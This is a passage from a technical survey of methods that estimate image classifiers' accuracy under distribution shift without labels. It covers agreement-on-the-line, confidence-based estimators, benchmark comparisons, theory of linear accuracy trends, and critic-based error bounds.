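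Difference of confidences (DoC), which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, estimates OOD accuracy as ID accuracy minus the drop in average confidence from ID to OOD data. The estimate is still correct if the network is overconfident by the same amount on both.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg and colleagues, uses labelled ID data to choose a threshold so that the share of ID inputs with confidence above it equals the ID accuracy. ATC then estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD inputs with confidence above the same threshold. One variant replaces confidence with negative entropy, which depends on all the class probabilities.

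Suppose a network has 90% accuracy and 94% average confidence on ID data, and 85% average confidence on OOD data. AC estimates 85%, and DoC estimates 90 − (94 − 85) = 81%. If 90% of the ID inputs but only 78% of the OOD inputs have confidence above 0.7, ATC sets its threshold at 0.7 and estimates 78%. (The appendix of Baek and colleagues prints DoC with the sign of the fall reversed, which would give 99% and is presumably a misprint.)

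In *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm*, Yu and colleagues (2022) label the OOD inputs with the network's own predictions and train a new network on those labels. The projection norm is the distance between the new network's weights and those of a network trained on ID data, and a larger distance predicts a larger error. Without labelled data to convert it to an accuracy, the distance can only rank cases from better to worse.

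Naive agreement uses the OOD agreement rate directly as the estimate of OOD accuracy. This estimate is correct when the generalization disagreement equality (GDE) holds on the OOD data.

### The comparison of 2022

Baek and colleagues compared these methods on ten shifts. The table gives the mean absolute error (MAE) over the networks in each collection, in percentage points, with the lowest in bold.

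| OOD data | Naive agreement | AC | DoC | ATC | ALine-S | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 5.98 | 4.51 | 3.87 | 1.21 | 1.17 | **1.11** |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 5.42 | 8.23 | 7.64 | 4.35 | **3.93** | **3.93** |
| ImageNet-V2 | 6.70 | 66.2 | 11.50 | **1.14** | 2.08 | 2.06 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 3.47 | 4.47 | 3.93 | 1.78 | 1.75 | **1.45** |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 2.57 | 5.94 | 5.49 | **1.31** | 1.97 | 1.32 |
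| CIFAR-10 with altered saturation | 4.14 | 2.03 | 1.51 | 0.69 | 0.77 | **0.41** |
| FMoW-WILDS | 8.99 | 2.89 | 2.60 | 1.53 | 1.44 | **1.30** |
| RxRx1-WILDS | 8.69 | 2.46 | 0.75 | 2.97 | 0.52 | **0.27** |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 6.79 | 13.30 | 13.57 | 11.93 | 8.31 | **5.47** |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 7.35 | **4.46** | 5.02 | 12.12 | 6.01 | 4.95 |

ALine-D had the lowest error on seven of the ten shifts. ATC was clearly better on ImageNet-V2 and better by a hundredth of a point on snow, and AC was better on iWildCam. The paper's abstract claims that the method beats its rivals even where accuracy doesn't follow a line, which is true of Camelyon17 but not of iWildCam.

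ALine-D's lead over ATC is small on most of the shifts where ALine is supposed to work. Over the first eight rows, its average error is 1.5 points and ATC's is 1.9, but most of that difference comes from RxRx1. Without RxRx1, the averages are 1.65 and 1.72. The large gaps between the two methods are on Camelyon17 and iWildCam, where the agreement rates don't lie on a line and a careful user would discard the ALine estimates. ALine-D is better than naive agreement on every row, usually by several points, so correcting for the ID gap and the slope is worthwhile.

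The error of 66.2 points for AC on ImageNet-V2 is hard to believe. The fitted accuracy line predicts about 69% accuracy on ImageNet-V2 for a network with 80% on ImageNet, so an error that large would require an average confidence near 3%. A fault in the computation seems more likely, and the figure should not count against AC.

This test comes from the paper that introduced ALine, and its set-up helped both sides. For ATC, AC and DoC, the paper reports the better of two results, with and without temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant fitted on ID data. Choosing the better result requires OOD labels, so a real user might do worse. Two other choices favoured ALine. The paper used a simpler version of DoC than the one Guillory and colleagues had found best, because the best version needs information from several OOD datasets. ALine also used the whole collection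 of networks for each estimate, while the confidence methods used only the network being evaluated.

The paper compares ALine-D with the projection norm separately, on the newly trained ResNet18 described earlier. The R² with true accuracy was 0.974 for ALine-D and 0.973 for the projection norm, and the rank correlations were 0.995 for ALine-D and 0.98 for the projection norm. The paper calls ALine-D's correlation stronger, but a difference this small on one network is close to a tie.

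### Why confidence misleads for weak networks

ATC's errors were concentrated in networks with low OOD accuracy, while ALine-D did about equally well on good and bad networks. Baek and colleagues note that Garg and colleagues and Yu and colleagues had seen the same weakness in ATC, but say little about its cause. Writing out ATC's error shows where it can come from. If $t$ is the threshold, then

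$$\text{estimate} - \text{accuracy} = P[\text{wrong, confidence above } t] - P[\text{right, confidence below } t].$$

ATC chooses $t$ so that confident mistakes and hesitant correct answers are equally common on ID data, but their rates can differ under a shift. If 25% of the OOD inputs are confident mistakes and 8% are hesitant correct answers, ATC estimates 77% accuracy for a network whose true accuracy is 60%.

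The first term can't exceed the network's error rate, so the estimate can be at most 5 points too high for a network with 95% OOD accuracy, but up to 60 points too high for one with 40%. The same limit applies to AC, since confidence never exceeds 100%. Weak networks aren't always overconfident, but when they are, the estimate can be much further off.

Some distribution shifts lead networks to make confident mistakes. *ODP-Bench* describes networks trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of face photos in which most blond people are women. These networks tend to confidently classify blond men as not blond.

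AC has a further problem with two classes, because the larger of two probabilities is never below 50%. It therefore correctly predicts the accuracy of a network at chance level only if the network assigns 50% to each class on every image. Some networks do fall to chance at the new hospital in Camelyon17, where AC's average error was 13 points.

ALine avoids this problem because it never uses a network's confidence, and weak networks lie on the same line as strong ones when the line holds. Unlike confidence-based methods, it would also work with a commercial product that returns only "tumour" or "no tumour".

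The size of ALine's lead should therefore depend on how many weak networks the collection contains. ATC did better than ALine on ImageNet-V2, where the collection was about 50 published, pretrained networks. This fits the explanation, though one dataset isn't enough to establish it. A user who wants to evaluate one good network may gain less from ALine than the averages suggest.

### A benchmark of rankings

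*ODP-Bench* provides a more independent comparison because it proposes no estimator of its own. It tests ten methods on 29 OOD datasets with 1,444 networks. The datasets include corrupted and re-collected photos, changes of style and background, six WILDS datasets, and three whose test data are a subgroup on which networks do badly. The benchmark excludes methods that require extra training, such as the projection norm.

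For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between a method's scores for the networks and the networks' true accuracies, and they called the method effective if the correlation was above 0.7. They used rank correlation because only a few of the ten methods estimate accuracy itself. They also ranked networks of different architectures together. Some earlier papers had compared only networks of the same architecture, which mostly gave correlations above 0.95.

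The table lists six of the methods, three of them new here. Confidence optimal transport with thresholding (COTT) measures how far the predicted probabilities must move to match the class frequencies in the ID data, and then applies a threshold. Neighbourhood invariance (NI) measures how often a network's prediction stays the same when the input is slightly altered. The nuclear norm is computed from the matrix of all predicted probabilities and is high when a network's predictions are confident and spread over many classes.

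| OOD data | Agreement | ATC | COTT | NI | Nuclear norm | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.990 | 0.818 | 0.934 | 0.884 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.986 | 0.845 | 0.260 | 0.958 |
| FMoW | 0.859 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.299 | 0.716 | 0.172 |
| iWildCam | 0.508 | 0.669 | 0.618 | 0.540 | 0.103 | 0.341 |
| RxRx1 | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.979 | −0.538 | 0.882 | −0.738 |
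| Camelyon17 | −0.637 | 0.296 | 0.668 | −0.513 | 0.632 | −0.506 |
| Mean of all datasets | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Datasets above 0.7 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 15 | 7 | 5 |

(The NI figures cover 27 datasets, because the method does not apply easily to the two text datasets.)

Agreement and ATC have about the same average correlation. Agreement has the highest correlation of all ten methods on 11 datasets and ties for the highest on another. It has a higher correlation than ATC on 18 datasets and a lower one on 10. Its average is no higher than ATC's because it fails badly on a few datasets. Its correlation is −0.64 on Camelyon17 and −0.53 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, so it tends to rank worse networks above better ones there.

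It is unclear which method the benchmark calls "agreement". The list of methods describes it as using agreement-on-the-line and cites Baek and colleagues, which suggests ALine. But the discussion of results attributes the method's success to the GDE, and the appendix on calibration treats the paper by Jiang and colleagues as its source, which suggests naive agreement. The benchmark paper gives no formula for the method. The results therefore support agreement between networks as a signal, but they can't be credited to ALine in particular.

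Even if the method was ALine-S, a rank correlation would not test its main feature. ALine-S applies the same line to every network's ID accuracy, so if the slope is positive, it ranks the networks by ID accuracy, whatever the intercept. ALine-D can rank them differently, but the rank correlation for ALine-S would only show whether networks that do better on ID data also do better on OOD data. The benchmark doesn't include ID accuracy as a baseline, so it can't show how much the agreement rates add.

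Good ranking does not guarantee accurate estimates, as ATC's results on RxRx1 show. ATC ranked the networks almost perfectly in the benchmark, with a correlation of 0.983, but in the 2022 comparison its estimates on the same shift were off by 3 points on average, eleven times ALine-D's error. The two studies used different networks, but both results can hold because a method that overestimates every network's accuracy by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. Agreement's success on RxRx1 despite the breakdown of calibration, mentioned earlier, is also in ranking, where ATC and COTT do as well.

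Results on PACS, a dataset of photos, art, cartoons and sketches, depended on pretraining. ATC, NI and COTT ranked networks better when the networks started from CLIP weights than from weights pretrained on labelled images, while agreement did best with the labelled-image weights. Agreement may therefore work less well on fine-tuned foundation models.

### Estimators of 2025 and 2026

In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) tested twelve scores on two different tasks, ranking many networks on one dataset and following one network across many datasets. A hospital choosing between products faces the first task, and one that monitors a single product as scanners and patients change faces the second.

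Their preferred score is the nuclear norm, which some of them had proposed in an earlier paper. For one network across many test sets, the score's average R² with the true accuracy was 0.984, compared with 0.891 for ATC. For many networks on one test set, its average rank correlation was 0.883, compared with 0.760 for ATC. To convert the score into an accuracy, they fitted a line on artificially corrupted photos, and real shifts such as ImageNet-V2 fell close to it. Labelled ID data are enough to fit such a line, because corrupting a photo doesn't change its label. The score became less reliable when the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as frequent as the most common, which would be a concern in screening for a rare disease.

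None of the twelve scores is an agreement rate. Deng and colleagues note that many agreement methods require several models, and they consider only scores from a single classifier. *ODP-Bench* allows an indirect comparison, with agreement averaging 0.67 and the nuclear norm 0.46. But the nuclear norm's rank correlation on ImageNet-V2 was 0.939 in the study by its proposers and 0.260 in the benchmark, while ATC's was 0.99 in both. The two studies used different collections of networks, so the nuclear norm seems to depend much more on that choice than ATC does.

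Other recent work, such as *ODD* (2025), uses disagreement to bound a model's error instead of estimating it.

Networks trained on the same data share mistakes, which limits how well their agreement predicts accuracy. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a reference model, either CLIP or the similar SigLIP, trained on a much broader collection of images and text. The method, FRAP, first rescales the reference model's scores to bring its probabilities as close as possible to those of the network under evaluation. It then averages the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model. Finally, it measures how well the network's probabilities match this average and counts the images above a threshold, which it sets on labelled ID data as ATC does.

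They tested it on 18 shifts with several architectures, three random seeds and checkpoints from different stages of training. These are the average errors in percentage points:

| Method | Average MAE |
|---|---|
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 |
| COTT | 6.72 |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 7.32 |
| ATC (two variants) | 8.45 and 8.48 |
| Projection norm | 10.46 |
| AC | 12.30 |
| DoC | 12.70 |
| Naive agreement (GDE) | 14.87 |

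Agreement was the worst of the nine baselines overall. Its error was 25 to 31 points on three shifts, although it was the best baseline on the re-collected CIFAR-10 photos, at 7.0 points. Li and colleagues argue that agreement can rise under a shift even when the predictions are consistently wrong. Jiang and colleagues saw the same failure when networks trained on photos classified cartoons.

In tests that removed or replaced parts of FRAP, naive agreement with CLIP, meaning how often the network's answer matches CLIP's, had an average error of 10.32 points, or 9.21 with SigLIP instead. Agreement between networks trained alike had an error of 14.87, so using an outside model helped by about five points. But FRAP with a reference that produced random probabilities had an error of 8.10, lower than any of these, so much of its accuracy must come from the network's own probabilities and the threshold.

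FRAP's average error is only 0.19 points lower than that of COTT, the best existing method, and each method was best on six of the 18 shifts. The choice of reference also matters. With SigLIP and a fixed rescaling, the average error was 5.65, lower than for the recommended version, and the paper leaves open how to choose a reference.

Li and colleagues cite agreement-on-the-line but do not test ALine, although their seeds and checkpoints would have provided the networks it needs. Their result counts against naive agreement, which ALine-D had already beaten on all ten shifts in 2022. These studies do not compare ALine's estimates with those of COTT or FRAP on the same networks.

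## Theory of agreement and disagreement under distribution shift

ALine gives good estimates on shifts where the agreement line matches the accuracy line, but examples of such shifts do not explain why the lines match or when they will match again. Some theorists have looked for conditions under which accuracies or disagreement rates must fall on a line. Others do not rely on a linear relationship, and either assume that models make independent mistakes or bound the error in the worst plausible case.

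### Why accuracies fall on a line

Miller and colleagues derive the accuracy line from the distribution of the data. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) derives it from how much models' mistakes overlap. On ImageNet, the share of images on which two models are both right or both wrong is about 25 points higher than it would be if their mistakes were independent.

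The dominance probability of two models is the share of inputs that the less accurate model gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. If it is zero for every pair, each model is right on every input that a less accurate model gets right. Among 66 ImageNet models, the dominance probability was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs.

Their other condition limits the size of the shift. Three models divide the inputs into eight groups according to which of them are right. The group that all three get right and the group that all three get wrong do not matter, because a change in either moves all three accuracies equally. If each of the other six groups makes up a share $p$ of the ID data and $q$ of the OOD data, the condition is

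$$(1-\delta_1)\,p - \nu_1 \;\le\; q \;\le\; (1+\delta_2)\,p + \nu_2.$$

From ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, no group of images defined by any three of the 66 models lost more than 31% of its share ($\delta_1$) plus 0.5 percentage points ($\nu_1$), and none gained more than 38% ($\delta_2$) plus 0.8 points ($\nu_2$). So a group that makes up 10% of ImageNet can make up between 6.4% and 14.6% of ImageNet-V2.

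Take three ordered models with ID accuracies $\mu_1 \le \mu_2 \le \mu_3$. The gap between the first two accuracies consists of the inputs that only the weakest model gets wrong, and the gap between the last two consists of the inputs that only the strongest gets right. If the shift multiplied both gaps by the same factor, the three points would lie exactly on a line. The middle point can therefore leave the line through the other two only as far as the two factors can differ. Ignoring the small $\nu$ terms, its distance $r$ from that line satisfies

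$$r \le \frac{\delta_1+\delta_2}{2}\cdot\frac{2(\mu_3-\mu_2)(\mu_2-\mu_1)}{\mu_3-\mu_1}.$$

With the ImageNet-V2 values and model accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the full bound is 5.5 points. It rises to 8.4 points if the models are only roughly ordered, with dominance probabilities up to 5%. A better-placed line halves both bounds. In the actual data, every model was within 4.4 points of the line fitted to unscaled accuracies.

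Neither condition alone guarantees a linear trend. Without a limit on the shift, ordered models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could have accuracies of 50%, 90% and 90% afterwards. If the models' mistakes need not overlap, three models with the same initial accuracies could have 65%, 57% and 83% after a shift no larger than the one to ImageNet-V2.

The argument also makes probit scaling seem less special. Mania and Sra found that two line segments fitted the unscaled ImageNet accuracies almost as well as a single line fitted the probit-scaled ones (R² of 0.997 versus 0.998).

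Checking the size of the shift requires OOD labels, because the groups depend on which models are right. The condition can also fail when the accuracies lie almost exactly on a line. This happens from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, where covering every group requires $\delta_2$ = 1.7, which makes the bound nearly useless. Mania and Sra leave open why models trained in different ways make such similar mistakes.

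Their theory covers accuracy only, but it has a consequence for agreement. Suppose there are two classes, the models are ordered on both datasets, and their unscaled accuracies follow a line with slope $\alpha$ and intercept $\beta$. Two ordered models disagree only where the better one is right and the other wrong, so their agreement is one minus the difference between their accuracies. The shift multiplies this difference by $\alpha$, which gives

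$$\mathrm{Agr}_{OOD} = \alpha\,\mathrm{Agr}_{ID} + (1-\alpha).$$

The accuracy and agreement lines have the same slope, but their intercepts are equal only if $\beta = 1-\alpha$, meaning that a perfect model would stay perfect after the shift. With $\alpha$ = 1.2 and $\beta$ = −0.3, a model with 95% ID accuracy has 84% OOD accuracy, but the agreement line predicts 94%. Overlapping mistakes help explain the accuracy line, but complete overlap can make the agreement line differ from it.

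### When disagreement falls on a line

Lee and colleagues studied disagreement in a setting simple enough for exact formulas. Their networks have two layers, a first layer with fixed random weights and a second layer that is trained. Inputs are Gaussian, and the shift changes their covariance. The task is regression, and each label is a linear function of the input plus noise. Error is the average squared difference between output and label, and disagreement is the average squared difference between two networks' outputs.

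They define three kinds of disagreement:

- independent disagreement, between networks with different random weights and different training data;
- shared-sample disagreement, between networks with different weights but the same training data;
- shared-weight disagreement, between networks with the same random weights but different training data.

The formulas hold in the limit where the number of training examples $n$, the input dimension and the network width $N$ all grow in fixed proportion. Lee and colleagues look for a line by varying the width and keeping everything else fixed.

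| Setting | Independent and shared-sample disagreement | Shared-weight disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| $N > n$, no penalty on large weights | exact line | no line |
| $N > n$, with a penalty | approximate line | no line |
| $N < n$, no penalty | no line | no line |

In the case with an exact line, both kinds of disagreement have the form

$$\mathrm{Dis}_{ID} = c_{ID}\,V(N) + s_{ID}, \qquad \mathrm{Dis}_{OOD} = c_{OOD}\,V(N) + s_{OOD},$$

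and only $V$ depends on the width. Eliminating $V$ leaves a line with slope $a = c_{OOD}/c_{ID}$ and intercept $s_{OOD} - a\,s_{ID}$. Below $N = n$, other terms also change with the width, and the relation bends. Shared-weight disagreement contains two terms that vary with the width in different ways, so no single line can describe it.

The prediction error also follows a line with slope $a$, but its intercept can differ. For example, as the width grows, the random weights matter less, and two networks trained on the same data converge to the same predictions. Their shared-sample disagreement falls to zero on both datasets, so the disagreement line passes through the origin. The error doesn't fall to zero, because even an extremely wide network has learned from a limited number of noisy examples, so the error line need not pass through the origin.

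ALine would then use the wrong intercept, which the OOD error of a single model would be enough to correct in this theory.

Lee and colleagues also ran this kind of regression on real images, with 1,000 training examples and widths from 3,000 to 49,000. They used corrupted photos from CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet, as well as Camelyon17, with one hospital as ID data and another as OOD data. ID and OOD disagreement were linearly related in all three cases, although real images violate the Gaussian assumption. ID and OOD prediction error had no clear linear relationship, especially on the ImageNet photos and Camelyon17.

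ALine's R² check would not detect this pattern, but it didn't occur in Baek and colleagues' eight main shifts. Lee and colleagues attribute it to a change in how labels depend on inputs, which affects the error but not the disagreement, because disagreement doesn't involve labels. However, their models differ only in width. The deep networks that Baek and colleagues compared on Camelyon17 had widely scattered agreement rates, which would have warned a user. The theory also leaves out most of what distinguishes those networks, including learned features, classification and differences in architecture.

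### Estimates from independent errors

An older approach assumes that the models' mistakes are independent and solves for their accuracies from agreement rates on the new data alone, so it needs neither the line nor ID data. The earlier example with two equally accurate models used this independence assumption. With a third model, the accuracies don't have to be equal.

Take two classes and two models with accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$. If their mistakes are independent, their agreement rate is $g_{12} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$. Writing $u_i = 2a_i - 1$, which is 0 for a model at chance and 1 for a perfect one, turns this into

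$$2g_{12} - 1 = u_1u_2.$$

Three models give three such equations for three unknowns. Suppose they agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the inputs. The products are then $u_1u_2$ = 0.48, $u_1u_3$ = 0.32 and $u_2u_3$ = 0.24, so

$$u_1^2 = \frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24} = 0.64.$$

If the models beat chance, $u_1$ = 0.8, and dividing gives $u_2$ = 0.6 and $u_3$ = 0.4. The accuracies are then 90%, 80% and 70%. The reversed solution of 10%, 20% and 30% fits the agreement rates equally well, as in the two-model example.

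Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, give this solution in terms of error rates. They had in mind a setting where independence is more plausible than for networks trained on the same slides. In NELL, a system that learns language from text, one classifier uses a noun phrase's spelling, such as an ending in "burgh", to decide whether it names a city, and another uses the words around it, such as "mayor of".

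Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, argues that this formula does not follow from independence as it is usually defined. The formula requires mistakes to be independent over the whole dataset, while the usual assumption is independence within each class. The two differ if both models find the same class harder. Suppose tumours appear in 10% of patches, and three models each recognise 60% of tumours and 99% of normal patches, with mistakes independent within each class. Each model is right on 95.1% of patches, but their mistakes coincide more often than the formula assumes because most of them are missed tumours. The formula therefore estimates accuracy at 96.6%, which understates the error rate by almost a third.

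Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, avoid this problem by estimating the accuracy on each class separately. They code the answers as +1 and −1 and replace agreement with covariance, which measures how much two models' answers vary together. If mistakes are independent within each class,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_i,f_j) = (1-b^2)(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1),$$

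where $b$ is the share of positive inputs minus the share of negative ones, and $\pi_i$ is model $i$'s balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes. The right side is again a product of one factor per model, so three models are enough to solve for the factors. With $b$ and each model's share of positive answers, the accuracy on each class follows. In the tumour example, this gives exactly 60% and 99%.

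The share of tumours at a new hospital is usually unknown. Jaffe and colleagues estimate it from how the answers of three models vary together, which requires independence among triples of models as well as pairs. Their method also requires more than half of the models to beat chance. Its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of unlabelled inputs, the same rate as if the share were estimated from true labels.

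Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, extend the idea to any number of classes and to losses that depend on predicted probabilities. They split each input into three parts that are independent given the class, and each part contributes separately to the model's loss. They prove that the expected loss on the new data can be recovered without assuming that the new data resemble the training data. The method needs more unlabelled inputs when there are more classes, when a class is rare, or when the parts contain little information about the class. The number needed does not grow with the number of model parameters.

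Their result still needs a version of the assumption that models beat chance. If the labels for the digits 0 and 1 were swapped between training and testing, the change would be undetectable from the images alone. The method therefore computes the lowest loss over all permutations of the class labels, which equals the true loss only if the model's predictions are at least roughly aligned with the true labels.

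None of these methods requires a small shift, which is a considerable advantage over the agreement line. However, they require an assumption about the models' mistakes on the unlabeled data.

### What shared mistakes do to the estimate

If two models are wrong together on a share $c$ of the inputs beyond what independence implies, the equation becomes

$$2g_{12} - 1 = u_1u_2 + 4c.$$

If $c$ is five percentage points for every pair of the three models above, their agreement rates rise to 84%, 76% and 72%. The formula then estimates their accuracies as 95%, 88% and 79%, while their true accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

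The estimates are worse if only some of the models share mistakes. If the extra five points of shared error apply only to the two weaker models, their agreement rises from 62% to 72% and the other rates stay the same. The formula then gives 80% for the best model, 91% for the second and 77% for the third. It overestimates the two weaker models because they share mistakes, and underestimates the best model because it doesn't share those extra mistakes. Three equations in three unknowns usually have a solution, so the agreement rates give no sign of the problem.

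Such overlap is normal for image classifiers. Mania and Sra cite agreement on ImageNet 25 points higher than independent errors would produce. In a two-class problem, the same excess would make two models with 75% accuracy look 93% accurate if their accuracy were estimated from agreement by assuming independent errors.

Platanios and colleagues try to relax the assumption. For $N$ models, there are $2^N - 1$ unknown error rates, one for each group of models that could be wrong together, but only $2^N - N - 1$ equations, one for each group of two or more models whose agreement can be measured. Many solutions fit these equations, so the method chooses the one in which the models' mistakes are closest to independent. On two real datasets, the resulting estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. This works if the dependence is mild. For networks trained alike, the least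 dependent solution is likely to overestimate accuracy, for the same reason as in the examples above.

More information can also reduce the ambiguity. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues, 2015) detects strongly dependent classifiers without labels and allows for the dependence when estimating accuracy. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints between classes. If two classes exclude each other and the classifiers assign an input to both, at least one classifier must be wrong. A tumour detector that answers a single yes-or-no question has no such constraints.

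### Bounding the error with a critic

A hospital may care more about how low a model's accuracy could be than about the best estimate of it. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive an upper bound on the OOD error of a single classifier. They train a second model, called a critic, to agree with the classifier on ID data and disagree with it as much as possible on OOD data.

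Let $D_{ID}(h,h')$ and $D_{OOD}(h,h')$ be the disagreement rates of two models on the two datasets. Their disagreement discrepancy is

$$\Delta(h,h') = D_{OOD}(h,h') - D_{ID}(h,h').$$

A classifier's error is its disagreement with the true labelling $y^*$, so

$$\mathrm{Err}_{OOD}(h) = \mathrm{Err}_{ID}(h) + \Delta(h,y^*).$$

The last term is unknown. But if the critic $h'$ has at least as large a discrepancy as the true labelling, replacing $y^*$ with $h'$ can only increase the right side:

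$$\mathrm{Err}_{OOD}(h) \le \mathrm{Err}_{ID}(h) + \Delta(h,h').$$

Suppose a classifier has 5% ID error, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of the ID images and 28% of the OOD images. The discrepancy is 25 points, so the OOD error is at most 30%.

The last part of the bound is a margin for sampling error. At 99% confidence, it adds 4.8 points with 5,000 held-out images from each source and at least 18 points with 68 OOD images, as in some of the paper's test sets.

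The bound assumes that the true labelling is no worse for the classifier than the critic. The critic is a linear model on the classifier's internal features or on its logits, the raw scores it gives to the classes. The assumption is plausible because the critic is trained specifically to make the classifier fail, while the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. Rosenfeld and Garg also cite evidence that simple functions of a network's features can remain accurate under a shift. Earlier bounds had to cover every pair of models in a class and were usually too loose to use, while this one concerns a single classifier.

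Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so no one can confirm it on a new shift without labels. But it is easier to judge than calibration on unseen data, and Rosenfeld and Garg identified in advance a case where it should fail. Domain-adversarial training adjusts a network's features until a discriminator can't tell ID inputs from OOD inputs. A critic with discrepancy $\Delta$ can be used as a discriminator by guessing "OOD" wherever it disagrees with the classifier. When the two sources are equally common, this guess is right with probability $(1+\Delta)/2$. Features that make ID and OOD inputs indistinguishable therefore force $\Delta$ to be small, even if the classifier's OOD error is large.

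They tested the bound at 99% confidence on 11 image datasets with several architectures and training methods. The table also includes COT, which is COTT without its threshold. A prediction holds if the true error is no higher than the predicted error.

| Method | MAE, ordinary features | Predictions that held | MAE, domain-adversarial features | Predictions that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
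| Critic on logits | 15.0 | 98.9% | 9.4 | 75.0% |
| Critic on logits, no sampling margin | 8.3 | 75.6% | 6.4 | 41.7% |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 | 18.3% |
| COT | 6.9 | 25.6% | 8.1 | 18.3% |
| DoC | 10.5 | 16.7% | 10.9 | 1.7% |

With ordinary features, the bound from the logits held at almost exactly the stated rate, but was on average 15 points from the true error. Bounds from the full features always held but were nearly twice as far off, because a critic with more features can disagree in more ways. The confidence-based methods were closer on average, but they overestimated accuracy on at least 70% of the shifts. They were designed to give estimates rather than guaranteed bounds, but an unbiased estimate would err in each direction about equally often. Rosenfeld and Garg adjusted these methods to be more cautious, using the other datasets to set the adjustment. The adjusted methods came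 somewhat close to the desired coverage, but with a higher average error than the critic's bound. The comparison didn't include ALine.

Unlike ALine, the critic needs only one classifier and gives a hospital a lower bound on that classifier's accuracy, which may be well below the true accuracy.

### A flaw in the critic's training

The bound depends on how well training finds a critic with a large discrepancy. A disagreement rate changes in jumps as answers flip, so training can't maximize it directly and instead minimizes a smooth substitute loss. If the resulting critic disagrees too little, the bound comes out too low and may be false.

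Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that when there are more than two classes, minimizing Rosenfeld and Garg's loss need not maximize the disagreement discrepancy, even with unlimited data and a critic of unlimited flexibility.

The ideal critic disagrees with the classifier on every input that is more common in the OOD data than in the ID data. When a critic gives all $K$ classes the same score on some input, the agreement loss pulls it towards the classifier's answer with strength $(K-1)/K$, weighted by how common the input is in the ID data. The disagreement loss pushes it away with strength $1/2$, weighted by how common the input is in the OOD data. With two classes, both strengths are $1/2$, so the critic ends up on the correct side. With ten classes, they are 0.9 and 0.5, so the critic disagrees only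 if the input is at least 1.8 times as common in the OOD data as in the ID data. It wrongly agrees on inputs that are between 1 and 1.8 times as common.

Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that penalizes only the probability the critic gives to the classifier's answer, and give a proof that it is consistent for any number of classes. With more than two classes, the result seems to need another condition. For an input 1.25 times as common in the OOD data as in the in-distribution data, the new loss is lowest when the critic gives the classifier's answer a probability of 0.44. If the remaining 0.56 is spread evenly over nine other classes, that answer is still the critic's most probable class, so the critic agrees with the classifier where it should disagree.

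The experimental evidence for the new loss is stronger. Marchant and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of them. It also brought the bounds' observed failure rates closer to the stated rates at most confidence levels. At the strictest levels, though, the bounds from both losses failed more often than stated. This may be partly because some of the models came from domain-adversarial training.

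They also altered OOD images to make the true error exceed the bound by as much as possible. The new loss found the largest discrepancy in every case when half of the images were altered, and in 87.5% of cases when none were. The old and new losses are equivalent for tasks with two classes, such as detecting tumours, so the correction does not change the bound for those tasks.

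## Distribution shifts on which the method fails

ALine gives bad estimates in three situations. On some shifts, neither the accuracies nor the agreement rates fall on a line. On others, accuracy follows a line that slopes downwards, so the networks with the highest ID accuracy have the lowest OOD accuracy. And sometimes all the networks make the same new mistake, so agreement stays high while accuracy collapses.

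### Shifts with no line

Of the eight main shifts that Baek and colleagues studied, only Camelyon17 and iWildCam showed no linear trend. In the version of Camelyon17 that Kim and colleagues used, networks train on 302,436 tissue patches from three hospitals, and the OOD data are 85,054 patches from another hospital. iWildCam contains photos of 182 species of wild animals taken by automatic cameras. The 129,809 training photos come from 243 cameras, and the 42,791 OOD photos come from other cameras, with new viewing angles and backgrounds.

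Networks with the same ID accuracy can differ widely on such data because the training data don't determine which features a network should use. Researchers call this underspecification. Suppose that at the training hospitals, both the shape of the cell nuclei and the shade of the stain identify tumours correctly on 95% of patches. A network that relies on shape and one that relies on shade then have the same ID accuracy. If the new hospital stains all its slides darker, the shape network still has 95% accuracy, but the shade network may fall to chance. Networks that combine the two features have accuracies in between.

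The agreement rates scatter for the same reason. Two networks that rely on shape still agree at the new hospital, but a network that relies on shape and one that relies on shade disagree more often there, even though both pairs may have agreed equally often at the old hospitals.

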